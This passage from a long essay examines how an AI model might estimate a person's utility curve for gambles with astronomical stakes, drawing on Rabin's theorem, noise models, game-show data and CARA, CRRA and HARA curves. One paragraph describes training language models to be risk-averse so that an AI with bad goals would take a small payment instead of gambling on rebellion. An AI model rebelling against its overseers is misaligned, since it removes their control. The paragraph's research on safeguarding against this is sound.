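In their model, a sum X leaves a mental impression r, which is log X plus a random error with variance ν². The person also has a rough idea of what sums to expect, and the logarithm of those sums has variance σ². Because her impression is unreliable, she does best to adjust it toward what she expects. Her estimate of X is then proportional to e^(βr), where

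β = σ²/(σ² + ν²).

With any error at all, β is below 1, so she underestimates how much larger a big sum is than a small one. Suppose she can have C for sure or a chance p of winning X. She is equally likely to choose either option when

X/C = (1/p)^(1/β).

Without error, that ratio would be 1/p, where the gamble's average payoff equals the sure amount. With error, the prize has to be larger. Khaw and colleagues apply the model to a person in a 1951 experiment who could pay five cents for an even chance of a prize. He accepted half the time when the prize was about 10.7 cents, rather than the break-even 10. The extra 7% looks like risk aversion, although in the model he maximizes his average wealth. This percentage stays the same at every scale, while the premium in expected utility theory nearly disappears when the stakes are small.

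To test this, Khaw and colleagues gave 20 Columbia University students several hundred choices each between a sure amount, ranging from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58% chance of a prize one to four times as large. They avoided round numbers so that the students would estimate instead of calculating, and repeated each choice several times in random order. The students often gave different answers to the same question. How often they gambled depended mainly on the ratio of the prize to the sure amount, as the model predicts. The pooled data favored a single curve for all amounts over a separate curve for each by a factor of more than 400,000, although choices at $31.40 fit less well. Students who chose more erratically were also more risk averse, and a replication by another group found the same.

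The model explains one version of Mara's bet better than the other. In a choice between $100 for sure and an even chance of $210 or nothing, the prize is 2.1 times the sure amount. The man in the 1951 experiment was indifferent at a ratio of 2.14, so a person like him would refuse this bet slightly more often than not. But in Mara's original flip, she is equally likely to gain $110 or lose $100. If she perceives both amounts with the same imprecision, she has no reason to give the smaller one more weight. With the level of noise that Khaw and colleagues fitted to the 1951 data, she would mistake $110 for less than $100 about one time in six. If she refuses the flip nearly every time, noise can't be the main reason.

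The assistant can check for noise in Mara's answers by asking her the same question several times, weeks apart and mixed in with other questions. It can then show her the average payoffs. If her answers vary and most of her caution disappears once she sees the averages, she was probably misjudging the amounts.

There is little reason to extend caution caused by noise to larger stakes. Khaw and colleagues argue that a person with such imprecise impressions is choosing as well as she can. The assistant can multiply exactly, so it would gain nothing by reproducing her imprecision. The model also allows utility to curve over large changes in wealth, but refusals caused by noise don't show how much it curves. The sure amounts in the experiment differed by less than a factor of six. A later paper, *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022), uses noise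 to explain why risk attitudes change with the stakes. It predicts a larger change when people put a dollar value on a gamble than when they choose between two options, so how the assistant asks could affect the answers it gets.

### Why replacing expected utility is not enough

Safra and Segal show that many other theories of choice under risk have the same problem with Rabin's theorem as expected utility if they still evaluate final wealth. For small changes to any particular gamble, a smooth theory behaves like expected utility with a utility curve specific to that gamble, so Rabin's reasoning can apply to these local curves. An assistant may therefore not avoid the problem by adopting another theory that evaluates final wealth.

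The proofs assume that the person prefers more wealth to less and dislikes any added risk that leaves the average unchanged. They also require some connection between the local curves, because otherwise refusals at different levels of wealth would belong to different curves and their bends could not be added together. One version assumes that the local curve shows more risk aversion as the gamble as a whole improves. Experiments on this assumption have had mixed results, but some of the proofs also work with the opposite assumption.

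In one of their examples, a person refuses Mara's flip everywhere in a $40,000 range of wealth, even though she has a 1-in-500 chance of falling to the bottom of that range. If her preferences satisfy the assumptions, at the top of the range she would turn down a gamble with a 99.8% chance of winning about $340 million and a 0.2% chance of losing $40,000.

Some theories avoid this result because they aren't smooth. Safra and Segal describe a person who compares each outcome with the overall value of the gamble and counts a dollar above that value half as much as a dollar below it. She refuses a 50–50 bet that risks $100 to win less than $200, but accepts a 50–50 bet of any size that pays more than twice what it risks. To extend their argument to theories with such kinks, Safra and Segal must also assume that a person refuses the small bet even when she faces other risks. An earlier version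 of their paper, *Are Universal Preferences Possible?*, suggests that assuming a single set of preferences over final wealth may be too strong.

*Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (Mu, Pomatto and colleagues, 2021) reaches a broader conclusion without considering any large bets. Suppose Mara's future wealth is already uncertain because of her job, her health and her investments, and her coin flip is independent of all this. For any target, such as ending up with at least $250,000, losing the flip makes her miss it only if she would otherwise have cleared it by less than $100. Winning lets her reach it if she would otherwise have fallen short by $110 or less. If her possible wealth is spread out widely enough, the second case is at least as likely as the first for every target, so accepting the flip never lowers her chance of reaching any level of wealth. Economists call this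 first-order stochastic dominance, and nearly every theory of choice under risk recommends the dominant option.

This requires only modest background risk. For Mara's flip, a standard deviation of about $2,000 is enough if her wealth follows a logistic distribution, which resembles a bell curve with thicker tails. The tails of a normal distribution are too thin for the theorem, so Mu and colleagues add a floor below which wealth cannot fall. With a floor of zero and average wealth of $300,000, their formula gives a required standard deviation of about $18,200. By comparison, they estimate that $100,000 in an American stock index fund has a standard deviation of about $15,000 over a year.

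Loss aversion doesn't avoid this result if a person considers all her risks together, because her total wealth is then rarely close enough to the reference point for a $100 coin flip to turn a gain into a loss. Yet people with large background risks do refuse small bets. Mu and colleagues cite a survey of an American bank's clients, who had a median wealth of over $10 million. Of these clients, 71% refused a hypothetical coin flip to win $550 or lose $500. The researchers conclude that a theory without narrow bracketing can't explain such refusals unless it lets people choose dominated options. Their conclusion requires the background risk to be independent of the bet and to have either a thick enough lower tail or a floor.

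Ordinary background risk can show that Mara should accept the $100 flip, but it gives the assistant no reason to choose the risky option for her in the test gamble. Choosing that option over the sure one means risking 10^20 times her resources for a much larger gain. By the theorem of Mu and colleagues, the risky option would be guaranteed to be dominant if she faced a background risk with thick tails and a standard deviation of about 2 × 10^20 times her present resources, but nothing in her life varies by nearly that much.

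### Whether Mara's reasons are mistakes

If loss aversion and narrow bracketing are mistakes, the assistant should leave them out when it chooses for Mara. Khaw and colleagues are not satisfied with the reply that people simply prefer to choose this way, and they quote Rabin and Thaler's observation that others can take money from such people with a very high chance of success and very little risk. The result on background risk also suggests that refusing can be a mistake. If Mara's other risks are large enough, refusing the flip makes her less likely to reach some levels of wealth and no more likely to reach any other.

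Stefánsson defends Samuelson's colleague against the charge of irrationality. He thinks the strongest argument against the colleague relies on Event-Wise Dominance. Under this principle, a person must prefer option B to option A overall if the possibilities can be divided into events so that she likes B at least as much as A given each event, and strictly more given one of them. Stefánsson's counterexample is a lottery with 100 tickets. Option A pays $3,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and nothing otherwise, while B pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34. If a cautious person knew that one of the first 34 tickets had come up, she might prefer B's certain $2,400. If she knew that a later ticket had come up, she would be indifferent, since both options would pay nothing. The principle then requires her to prefer B before the draw. But she may prefer A, since she will probably get nothing either way and A offers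 a larger prize for only a slightly higher risk of missing out. Anyone who finds this reasonable should reject the principle, and therefore the argument that the colleague was irrational.

This defense doesn't show that he was right to consider the single bet alone. Stefánsson credits the philosopher Johanna Thoma with pointing out that theories rejecting the principle can recommend refusing a bet on its own but accepting it as one of a lifetime's bets. So even if Mara's attitude to risk is rational, the assistant still has to decide which risks to consider together.

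Another defense of loss aversion is based on how losses feel. If losing $100 would upset Mara more than winning $110 would please her, the upset is itself bad for her, and a good assistant would take it into account. But the feeling is about a change from what she has or expects, so applying it to the test gamble requires a starting point, and there are several candidates. The table uses a logarithmic utility curve and counts losses of utility twice.

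| Mara's reference point | Value of the sure option | Value of the risky option |
|---|---|---|
| Her present resources | 46.05 | 46.05 |
| The sure option, 10^20 times her resources | 0 | −23.03 |
| The large prize, 10^40 times her resources | −92.10 | −92.10 |

She is indifferent if her reference point is what she has now or the large prize, but she chooses the sure option if her reference point is the sure option itself. To make her indifferent again, the large prize would have to be 10^60 times her resources, far more than all the starlight within reach. With γ = 0.5 she takes the gamble from any of these reference points, and with γ = 2 she takes the sure option from any of them. The reference point therefore matters most when her curve is close to logarithmic, and the assistant can't learn from her experience which one to use. If the assistant told her that the sure option was already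 hers and then asked whether she wanted to gamble with it, it could create the loss aversion it was trying to measure.

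## Asking a person about larger and larger stakes

One refused coin flip is weak evidence of how Mara would treat much bigger gambles, so the assistant needs to ask her about them. It could start with stakes she knows, raise them step by step and watch how her caution changes. Researchers have done this for stakes of up to a few million dollars, and their results depend heavily on how they asked.

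### Ways to measure an attitude to risk

The simplest method is to ask Mara how willing she is to take risks, say on a scale from 0 to 10. The assistant could also look at what she does, such as how she invests, drives and insures herself. Or it could have her choose between gambles. The gambles can be separate pairs in random order, as in the Georgia State experiment, or a price list, in which one option gets steadily better from row to row.

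*Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects* (Holt and Laury, 2002) contains the best-known price list. Option A pays $2.00 or $1.60, and option B pays $3.85 or $0.10. In the first row, each option has a 10% chance of paying its higher prize. The chance rises by ten percentage points per row until it reaches 100% in the tenth, where B is certain to pay more. The row in which a person switches from A to B measures her caution. Someone who cares only about the average payoff picks A four times and then switches.

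Suppose Mara fills in this list and then a second one with every prize multiplied by 90, so that A pays $180 or $144 and B pays $346.50 or $9. The table shows the relevant rows.

| Chance of the higher prize | Average of A | Average of B | γ at which A and B are equally good | Mara's choice, small prizes | Mara's choice, prizes 90 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $1.76 | $1.60 | −0.15 | A | A |
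| 50% | $1.80 | $1.98 | 0.15 | A | A |
| 60% | $1.84 | $2.35 | 0.41 | B | A |
| 70% | $1.88 | $2.73 | 0.68 | B | A |
| 80% | $1.92 | $3.10 | 0.97 | B | B |
| 90% | $1.96 | $3.48 | 1.37 | B | B |

Her five safe choices on the small list put γ between 0.15 and 0.41, and her seven on the large list put it between 0.68 and 0.97. If the assistant extended either value to the test gamble, it would choose the risky option. If she had made two more safe choices on the large list, her γ would be above 1.37 and the assistant would choose the sure option.

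These values of γ come from treating the prizes as all the money Mara had. If the assistant adds her $300,000 to the prizes, γ must be at least about 30,000 for the small list and 1,700 for the large list. This is Rabin's problem again, and it makes a measured γ useless unless one knows how much wealth the calculation included.

The design of the questions also affects the result. In *Measuring risk aversion with lists*, Bosch-Domènech and Silvestre found that removing some rows from Holt and Laury's list makes people look less risk averse. Asking people to name prices for gambles distorts the result more. Holt and Laury point to earlier experiments in which people demanded a high price to sell a gamble they owned, as if they liked risk, but offered a low price to buy one, as if they disliked it.

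### How far the methods agree

If these methods all measured the same trait, a person who looked cautious on one should look cautious on the others, and should still look cautious a year later. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, using 358 measures of risk preference and data from 579,114 people questioned repeatedly over the years. They estimated each method's reliability, meaning the share of the differences between people that is not random error. Reliability was 0.61 for people's descriptions of their willingness to take risks, 0.60 for reports of how often they did risky things, and only 0.25 for choices between gambles and similar tasks.

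The average correlation between two measures was 0.17. It was 0.41 between self-descriptions and 0.20 between gambling tasks, but about 0.1 or less between measures of different types. With a correlation of 0.1, one measure accounts for about 1% of the variation in the other. The measures may disagree because they capture different things. How often someone drives fast depends partly on whether she owns a car, and her answers on a price list depend partly on how well she handles numbers. Random error doesn't seem to be the main cause, because differences in reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in the correlations.

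Neither measure gives the assistant a reliable γ. Self-descriptions are more stable, but "7 out of 10" doesn't translate into a γ. Choices between gambles do, but they are noisy. Repeating the tasks would reduce the noise, and if the errors on different days were independent, the average of nine tasks with a reliability of 0.25 each would have a reliability of 0.75. But averaging can't show whether the tasks measure the attitude that matters for the test gamble.

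Every question about astronomical stakes also has to be hypothetical, since nobody can pay out the prizes. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones. In Holt and Laury's experiment, 93 people filled in a list with prizes 20 times the original size, first hypothetically and then for cash. With cash at stake, 44 became more cautious, 42 didn't change and 7 became less cautious. Later experiments are split on whether real payment makes a difference, so the size of this gap is uncertain. But more than half of these people changed how cautious they were once the money was real, even though the largest prize was only $77.

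### What happens as the stakes rise

Holt and Laury's participants made an average of 5.2 safe choices on the original list. When the researchers raised the cash prizes, the average rose to 6.0 at 20 times the original size, 6.8 at 50 times and 7.2 at 90 times. In the last group, 6 of the 18 people took option B only when they were certain to get its higher prize rather than $9. With hypothetical prizes of the same sizes, the averages were 4.9, 5.1 and 5.3.

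On this evidence, γ rises with the stakes even over a range of a few hundred dollars. Harrison et al. (2005) objected that participants had always filled in the small list first, so task order might explain part of the change. Holt and Laury responded with new data free of order effects and still found more caution with larger cash prizes.

The cause of the increase matters for the test gamble. *Rationality on the rise* (Fehr-Duda, Bruhin and colleagues, 2010) also found that people became more cautious about larger gains, but the curvature of the value they placed on money could not explain this. Most of the change came from a majority of participants who gave less weight to the chance of winning when the prize was high. If Mara is like them, her growing caution would be little evidence of how much more she could do with a larger prize.

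Researchers can rarely afford to offer stakes above a month's income, but television game shows can. *Risk Aversion and Expected Utility Theory: An Experiment with Large and Small Stakes* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2010) studies 252 episodes of the Italian game show *Affari Tuoi*. Each contestant holds a closed box containing a prize of up to €500,000 and opens other boxes to narrow down what hers might contain. She sometimes receives an offer to buy her box for a sure sum. Rejecting an offer puts an upper limit on her γ, and accepting one puts a lower limit on it.

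In one episode, a housekeeper whose box held either €1 or €100,000 turned down an offer of €33,000. If she thought of her wealth as €18,000, the average annual income in the sample, her γ was below about 0.77. If she thought of it as €180,000, her γ only had to be below about 3.2.

The results for all contestants depend on the wealth assumed in the same way. Counting a year's income as wealth, Bombardini and Trebbi estimate an average γ between 0.88 and 1.37, depending on their assumptions about how far ahead contestants look and what contestants infer from the offers. With ten years' income the estimate is about 3, and with no wealth it is about 0.5. When no remaining prize was above €25,000, they could not reject the hypothesis that contestants were neutral about risk on average. This is what Rabin's theorem implies for anyone with a sensible utility curve over wealth.

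An average γ near 1 gives the assistant little help, because the answer to the test gamble changes around 1. Counting no wealth favors the risky option, and counting ten years' income favors the sure one. Contestants differ widely, too. In the version of the model where they look ahead but learn nothing from the offers, γ has a mean of 1.19 and a standard deviation of 1.05, so about 43% of them would have a γ below 1. The type of curve is also in dispute. *Risk Attitude in Real Decision Problems*, which used 298 episodes of the same show, found that a CARA curve fits significantly better than a CRRA curve. On a CARA curve, extra money stops mattering at amounts far below the prizes in the test gamble, so the assistant would choose the sure option.

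The Dutch version of the show has the largest prizes, up to €5 million, with an average of about €400,000. *Deal or No Deal?* (Post, van den Assem and colleagues, 2008) compared it with the German and American versions and found moderate risk aversion on average. With hundreds of thousands of euros at stake, many contestants rejected offers worth more than 75% of the average remaining prize. But their choices depended heavily on their luck earlier in the game. Dutch contestants in a neutral position accepted 31% of offers, compared with 14% for unlucky contestants and 25% for lucky ones. One contestant, Frank, lost his chance at €500,000 and later turned down a sure €6,000 for an even chance of €10 or €10,000.

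Post and colleagues then had students play the game for real money in a classroom. One group played for up to €500 and another for up to €5,000. On average, both groups stopped in the same round, and the highest offers they rejected were almost the same percentage of the average remaining prize. This is hard to reconcile with Holt and Laury's results. It suggests that people judge a sum against what they had expected to win, so €100 looks large in the €500 game and small in the €5,000 game.

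If Mara does the same, a series of questions with rising stakes would change what it is meant to measure. After several questions about billions, a million might seem like nothing to her. The assistant could check for this by asking the same questions in a different order on another day.

### Lifetime income and the range of estimates

Surveys can ask about larger stakes than most experiments because nobody has to pay. In *Preference Parameters and Behavioral Heterogeneity*, Barsky, Juster and colleagues (1997) used thousands of older Americans' answers to a hypothetical question. Suppose you have a good job that guarantees your current income for life. Would you leave it for one with an even chance of doubling your income for life and an even chance of cutting it by a third? People who said yes then considered a possible cut of a half, and those who said no considered a cut of a fifth.

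With a CRRA curve, a person is indifferent to a job that might cut her income by a fraction c when

½ · 2^(1−γ) + ½ · (1 − c)^(1−γ) = 1.

The solution is γ = 1 for a cut of a half, γ = 2 for a cut of a third, and γ of about 3.76 for a cut of a fifth. Around 65% of people refused even the risk of a cut of a fifth, which puts their γ above 3.76. Only about 13% accepted the risk of a cut of a half, which puts theirs below 1. The respondents look far more cautious than the Italian contestants, but part of the difference may come from the question. It asks people to give up a good job they already have, so reluctance to change jobs counts as risk aversion. Later rounds of the survey used a version in which both jobs were new.

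*Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025), the latest meta-analysis, covers 1,021 estimates from 92 studies, which infer γ from how people's consumption moves over time, without asking them anything. Corrected for journals' tendency to publish larger estimates, the mean γ is 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance. A person with a γ of 1 would be indifferent between the test gamble and the sure option, while at 2 to 7 they would take the sure option.

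### Where the questions run out

The table compares the stakes in these studies with Mara's lifetime wealth of $300,000, converting euros to dollars at Post and colleagues' rate of $1.25 per euro.

| Gain | Multiple of Mara's wealth | Data |
|---|---|---|
| $346.50, Holt and Laury's largest prize | 0.001 | Real choices by 18 people |
| Doubling of lifetime income | 1 | Hypothetical answers from thousands of people |
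| €500,000, the largest Italian prize | 2 | Real choices in 252 episodes |
| €5 million, the largest Dutch prize | 21 | Real choices by 51 contestants |
| One year of the world's economic output | 4 × 10^8 | None |
| The sure option in the test gamble | 10^20 | None |
| The large prize in the test gamble | 10^40 | None |

The largest stake with usable data is therefore about 20 times Mara's wealth. The sure option is almost 19 orders of magnitude larger than that, and the large prize is almost 39 orders of magnitude larger. Even the figure of 20 overstates the range of the data, because a €5 million prize was always just one of several possible outcomes, and the average prize at the start of the Dutch game was less than twice Mara's wealth.

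The assistant could still ask Mara about larger sums, but her answers would become less informative as the sums grew. She has seen how people with a few million dollars live, but she could only guess what the output of a star would do for her.

Money also stops being a useful measure well before the stakes become astronomical. A billion times Mara's wealth would be $300 trillion, more than twice the world economy's yearly output of a little over $110 trillion. If she spent it, prices would soar, and her main gain would be power over other people. Her answer might then show how she feels about having that power rather than how much she values resources that nobody else is using.

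People also respond little to extra zeros. Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked separate groups how much they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. A hundredfold difference in birds barely changed people's answers, so there is little reason to expect Mara to distinguish 10^30 from 10^40.

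The assistant can test her for this by asking what sure multiple of her present resources she would value as much as an even chance of 10^30 times them or no change, and then asking the same about 10^40. With γ = 1, her answers should be 10^15 and 10^20. With γ = 2, both should be about 2, because either prize is far more than she could use. If she answers 10^15 both times, no CRRA curve fits. Her utility could in principle stop rising at around 10^30 times her present resources, but more likely she isn't taking in the numbers.

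Mara has so little else to go on that the wording of a question can decide her answer. The assistant could describe the sure option as 10^20 times what she has, as more than four million times the sunlight that Earth intercepts, or as 1/470 of the output of one ordinary star. All three descriptions are accurate, but the last makes the option sound small.

### Questions that might reach further

One alternative is to ask Mara about shares of all the resources humanity could ever reach. For example, would she prefer a sure tenth of them, or a 50% chance of half and a 50% chance of nothing? Shares never exceed 100%, so she doesn't need to grasp huge numbers. But this method works only for gambles between sizeable shares. In the test gamble, the large prize is about 0.2% of the starlight within reach, and the sure option is about 2 × 10^−23 of it, a share too small for anyone to picture.

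The evidence on such questions is mixed. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity with one that kills everyone. Only a minority thought the step from 80% dying to everyone dying was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80% dying. When the question described a very good long-term future for the survivors, most people thought the step to everyone dying was worse. It is encouraging that people took account of what was at stake, but this also means that Mara's answer would depend on which future the assistant described.

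Numbers of lives are another candidate, because a life means the same thing however many there are. But people don't value lives consistently either. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save each year to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when the disease killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 when it killed 290,000. Wording also affects people's choices. When Tversky and Kahneman (1981) offered a choice between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72% chose the safe program when the question described lives saved, and 22% did when it described deaths. Mara may also think she should be more careful with other people's lives than with her own resources.

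A more promising approach is to compare the large prize with something she knows. The assistant could ask whether she would rather have 20 times her present resources for sure or a gamble with equal chances of the large prize and no change. If she prefers the sure 20 times, the assistant can settle the test gamble without any curve. She presumably prefers 10^20 times her resources to 20 times, so if her preferences are consistent, she must prefer 10^20 times to the gamble.

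If she would rather gamble, the assistant learns much less. On a CRRA curve with γ above 1, her certainty equivalent for this gamble is about 2^(1/(γ−1)) times her present resources, which equals 20 times when γ is about 1.23. Her choice would therefore show only that her γ is below about 1.23. To narrow the range further, the assistant would have to raise the sure amount beyond anything people have experienced.

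The lifetime-income question is the closest to this that researchers have tried on a large scale, and its largest gain is a doubling of income. There is no good evidence that people give stable answers when one outcome is astronomical. Even someone who firmly prefers the sure 20 times could be choosing it because they haven't imagined what the large prize would buy. Mara might turn the prize down because she is thinking of more houses, and change her mind if the assistant told her it could mean a much longer life.

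## Fitting a curve to the answers and extending it

Even good answers from Mara would cover gains only up to about 20 times her wealth, so the assistant has to fill in the rest of her utility curve some other way. The usual method is to choose a formula, find the parameter that best reproduces her answers, and apply the same formula at any scale. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) suggests something like this for language models that make decisions for people. It proposes surveying the person or company that uses the model, calibrating a utility function to the answers, and training the model to choose according to that function. But a formula gives a result at every scale, including those where nobody has any evidence, and two formulas that fit Mara's answers about equally well can give completely different results for the test gamble.

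### CARA curves

On a CARA curve, Mara refuses a coin flip to lose $100 or gain $110 if

e^(100α) + e^(−110α) ≥ 2,

which requires an α of at least 0.00091 per dollar (0.0009084 before rounding). Her attitude to a bet doesn't depend on her wealth, so the assistant can set w = 0 at what she has now. Her utility is then 0 today and can never rise above 1. An even chance of unlimited wealth or no change has an expected utility of ½, and its certainty equivalent x satisfies

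1 − e^(−αx) = ½, so x = (ln 2)/α ≈ $763.

The assistant would therefore choose the sure option in the test gamble, but it would also choose a sure $764 over a 50% chance of all the starlight within reach.

Rabin worked out how such a person would invest if shares returned 6.4% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20%, and safe bonds returned 0.5%. On a CARA curve, the best amount to hold in shares is roughly their extra return over bonds divided by the product of α and the variance, which is 0.059/(0.00091 × 0.04), or about $1,600. She would hold the same $1,600 in shares whether she had $10,000 or $10 million.

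Fitting the curve to a larger bet helps only somewhat. Suppose Mara would pay up to $1,504 to avoid a coin flip for $30,000, as a person with a logarithmic curve and $300,000 would. The matching α is about 0.0000033, and an even chance of unlimited wealth is then worth about $207,000, which is less than she already has. A CARA curve always flattens out at a fixed dollar amount, which depends largely on the size of the bets in the assistant's questions.

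With CARA, the assistant does not need to decide how much of Mara's wealth to count. CARA is also a popular choice for shaping an AI's attitude to its own resources. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained language models toward a CARA attitude of this kind, with α = 0.01 per dollar. An agent with that attitude values an even chance of $100 at about $38, and an even chance of any sum at no more than about $69. The hope is that an AI with bad goals would accept a small, reliable payment for cooperating instead of gambling on a rebellion, and Dhoot and colleagues consider CARA's upper limit on utility an advantage. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* recommends CARA for the same reason. Such a limit on what an AI wants for itself may be prudent, but it is not evidence about what Mara wants, and an assistant trained this way would have to keep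 its own attitude out of her decisions.

### CRRA curves

CRRA curves don't flatten at a fixed number of dollars, but what they imply about the test gamble changes at γ = 1. The table shows how abrupt the change is and includes an everyday bet for comparison. The last column gives the chance of winning the large prize at which the gamble is exactly as good as the sure option.

| γ | Risk premium on a coin flip for 10% of Mara's wealth | Certainty equivalent of the risky option, as a multiple of present resources | Chance of the large prize needed to match the sure option |
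|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $1,353 | 9.8 × 10^36 | 1% |
| 1 | $1,504 | 10^20 | 50% |
| 1.1 | $1,654 | 1,023 | 99% |

With γ = 0.9, utility is proportional to w^0.1, which is 1 at present resources and 10^4 at the large prize. The average is 5,000.5, and the certainty equivalent is 5,000.5^10, or nearly 10^37. With γ = 1.1, utility is proportional to −w^(−0.1), which is −1 at present resources and −0.0001 at the large prize. The average is −0.50005, and the certainty equivalent is 0.50005^(−10), or about 1,023.

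The same formulas give the premiums on the coin flip. With γ = 0.9, the flip leaves Mara as well off as if she had

(½ · 1.1^0.1 + ½ · 0.9^0.1)^10 = 0.9955

of her wealth for sure, a premium of 0.45%. With γ = 1.1, it leaves her as well off as if she had

(½ · 1.1^(−0.1) + ½ · 0.9^(−0.1))^(−10) = 0.9945

of her wealth, a premium of 0.55%. The two premiums differ by 0.1% of her wealth, or $300 on a $30,000 bet. On the $100 flip they differ by less than half a cent.

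The assistant could hardly detect this difference. If Mara rounded her answer to the nearest $500, she would say $1,500 on all three curves. If the premium she named varied from day to day with a standard deviation of $1,000, the assistant would need about 180 independent answers for the gap between γ = 0.9 and γ = 1 to be twice the standard error. That calculation assumes her answers have no systematic bias, such as the loss aversion that makes people refuse the $100 flip.

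Changing the prizes hardly changes the γ at which Mara switches to the sure option. It would be about 1.01 even if the large prize were 10^60 times her resources instead of 10^40. When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit, and she gets most of it from the first few multiples of her wealth unless γ is very close to 1, whereas the last few multiplications by ten provide most of the utility when γ is below 1. If her answers clearly implied a γ of 3, the formula would at least give a stable result, but published estimates of γ fall on both sides of 1.

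The formula also ties Mara's attitude toward galaxies to her attitude toward poverty. Consider a coin flip that would either give her the large prize or take away part of her current wealth. With γ = 5 she would risk up to 16% of her wealth, and with γ = 2 she would risk up to half. With γ = 1.1 she would accept a flip that might leave her with only $293, and with γ at or below 1 she would accept one that might leave her with a single cent. So any CRRA curve on which she takes the risky option in the test gamble, and even one on which she narrowly rejects it, implies that she would risk destitution when few people would.

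The assistant could ask Mara about such a bet, and she would probably refuse it. On a CRRA curve, her refusal would imply that her γ is above 1 and that she should get the sure option. But she might refuse because she dreads being destitute, and the test gamble carries no such risk, since its worst outcome is the life she has now. A CRRA curve can't represent someone who is terrified of poverty and could also make good use of a galaxy.

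### When the answers are noisy

Because people's answers vary, economists usually fit a utility curve together with a model of noise. In the standard version, the probability that a person chooses X over Y is

F(U(X) − U(Y)),

where U is expected utility and F rises from near 0 to near 1, passing through ½ when the two options are equally good. The larger the difference in utility, the more reliably she picks the better option.

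Sung and Wincelberg show in *Risk Aversion Reversals* that this model makes strange predictions when the stakes change. In their example, Anne is more risk averse than Bob (her γ is 0.8 and his is 0.3) and more consistent (her noise variance is 0.5 and his is 1). The table shows how often the model predicts each of them will choose the sure amount.

| Choice | Anne | Bob | Anne, all sums tripled | Bob, all sums tripled |
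|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8, or an even chance of $4 or $12 | 60% | 57% | 62% | 65% |
| $10, or an even chance of $4 or $16 | 65% | 62% | 69% | 74% |
| $14, or an even chance of $6 or $22 | 64% | 63% | 68% | 77% |

Anne chooses the sure amount more often than Bob at the original stakes, but less often once the stakes triple. Multiplying all the sums by k multiplies a CRRA utility difference by k^(1−γ). Tripling the stakes therefore multiplies Anne's utility differences by 3^0.2, or 1.25, and Bob's by 3^0.7, or 2.16. Bob's preference for the sure amount starts weaker but grows faster relative to his noise. In the last row, raising the sums by about 16% is enough to reverse their order.

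An economist who fitted the same model to the tripled choices alone would conclude that Bob was the more risk tolerant of the two, even though he chose the safe option more often. Sung and Wincelberg think people don't behave this way, and cite an experiment by Bruner in which the more risk-averse participants made fewer mistakes.

Letting each person have a different kind of noise doesn't remove the problem. Neither does letting the noise vary from one pair of options to another, provided similar pairs have similar noise, or applying the noise to certainty equivalents instead of utilities. Sung and Wincelberg prove that what matters is the curves themselves. If A is more risk averse than B, reversals are unavoidable exactly when the ratio of their second derivatives,

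u_B″(x)/u_A″(x),

has no upper limit. For two CRRA curves with coefficients a > b, this ratio is (b/a)·x^(a−b), which grows forever as x rises. For two CARA curves it is (b/a)·e^((a−b)x), which grows even faster. When the ratio does have a limit, some patterns of noise still produce reversals, but the curves no longer force them.

Mara is only one person, so the theorem matters most if the assistant uses other people's answers to fill gaps in hers. It might find that she is more cautious than 70% of survey respondents at small stakes, then look up what such people do at larger ones. A noisy CRRA model could wrongly predict that she is less cautious than average as soon as the stakes rise.

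The model also makes odd predictions about a single person. Suppose Mara's γ is 1.1 and the assistant multiplies every sum in an everyday question by 10^20. Her utility differences become a hundred times smaller, so the model predicts that she will answer almost at random. If her γ is 0.9, they become a hundred times larger, and the model predicts that she will hardly ever make a mistake. Neither prediction seems a plausible account of how people would think about astronomical stakes.

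### More flexible curves

An obvious response is a formula with more parameters. Wang and colleagues tried this with six language models, fitting many families of curves to each model's choices between gambles. The best family differed from model to model, and its accuracy on choices left out of the fitting ranged from 60% to 94%. They warn against interpreting a fitted curve before checking that it predicts well. The assistant should make the same check with Mara, but the answers it holds back would come from the same range of stakes as the rest, so a good score would be little evidence that the curve predicts her choices beyond that range.

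Holt and Laury's own curve shows how badly a good fit can extrapolate. Mara's answers to their two price lists fit no single γ, because she grew more cautious as the prizes rose. To capture the same pattern in their own data, Holt and Laury used an expo-power curve, which combines the CARA and CRRA formulas:

u(x) = (1 − exp(−a·x^(1−r)))/a, with a = 0.029 and r = 0.269,

where x is the prize in dollars. This curve predicts exactly Mara's answers, five safe choices on the small list and seven on the large one. But it also levels off, so an even chance of unlimited wealth is worth only about $77. The curve fits prizes of up to $346.50 and is already absurd for prizes of a few thousand dollars.

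Expo-power curves are among those that force reversals. Sung and Wincelberg recommend three families that don't. Sum-ex curves are weighted sums of two CARA curves, and sum-power curves are weighted sums of two CRRA curves. In both cases the analyst fixes the two coefficients in advance, and people differ only in the weights. The remaining family is a restricted version of HARA, or hyperbolic absolute risk aversion, in which absolute risk aversion at wealth x is

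1/(c + βx).

A HARA curve with c = 0 is a CRRA curve with γ = 1/β. When people have different values of β, reversals return, so the recommended version uses the same β for everyone and varies only c.

These families may work well for comparing people over a moderate range of stakes, but they avoid reversals partly because their formulas fix in advance the curve's shape at very high stakes. On a HARA curve, relative risk aversion is x/(c + βx), which approaches 1/β as wealth grows. If everyone has the same β, everyone has practically the same attitude to astronomical stakes, and Mara's answers affect only c. With β = 1, for example, her certainty equivalent for the risky option is about 10^20 × √(1 + c) times her resources, so she slightly prefers the risky option for any positive c. A sum-ex curve always has an upper limit. At large enough stakes, a sum-power curve follows whichever of its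 two CRRA curves has the lower γ, because that curve keeps rising after the other has slowed down.

### Averaging over candidate curves

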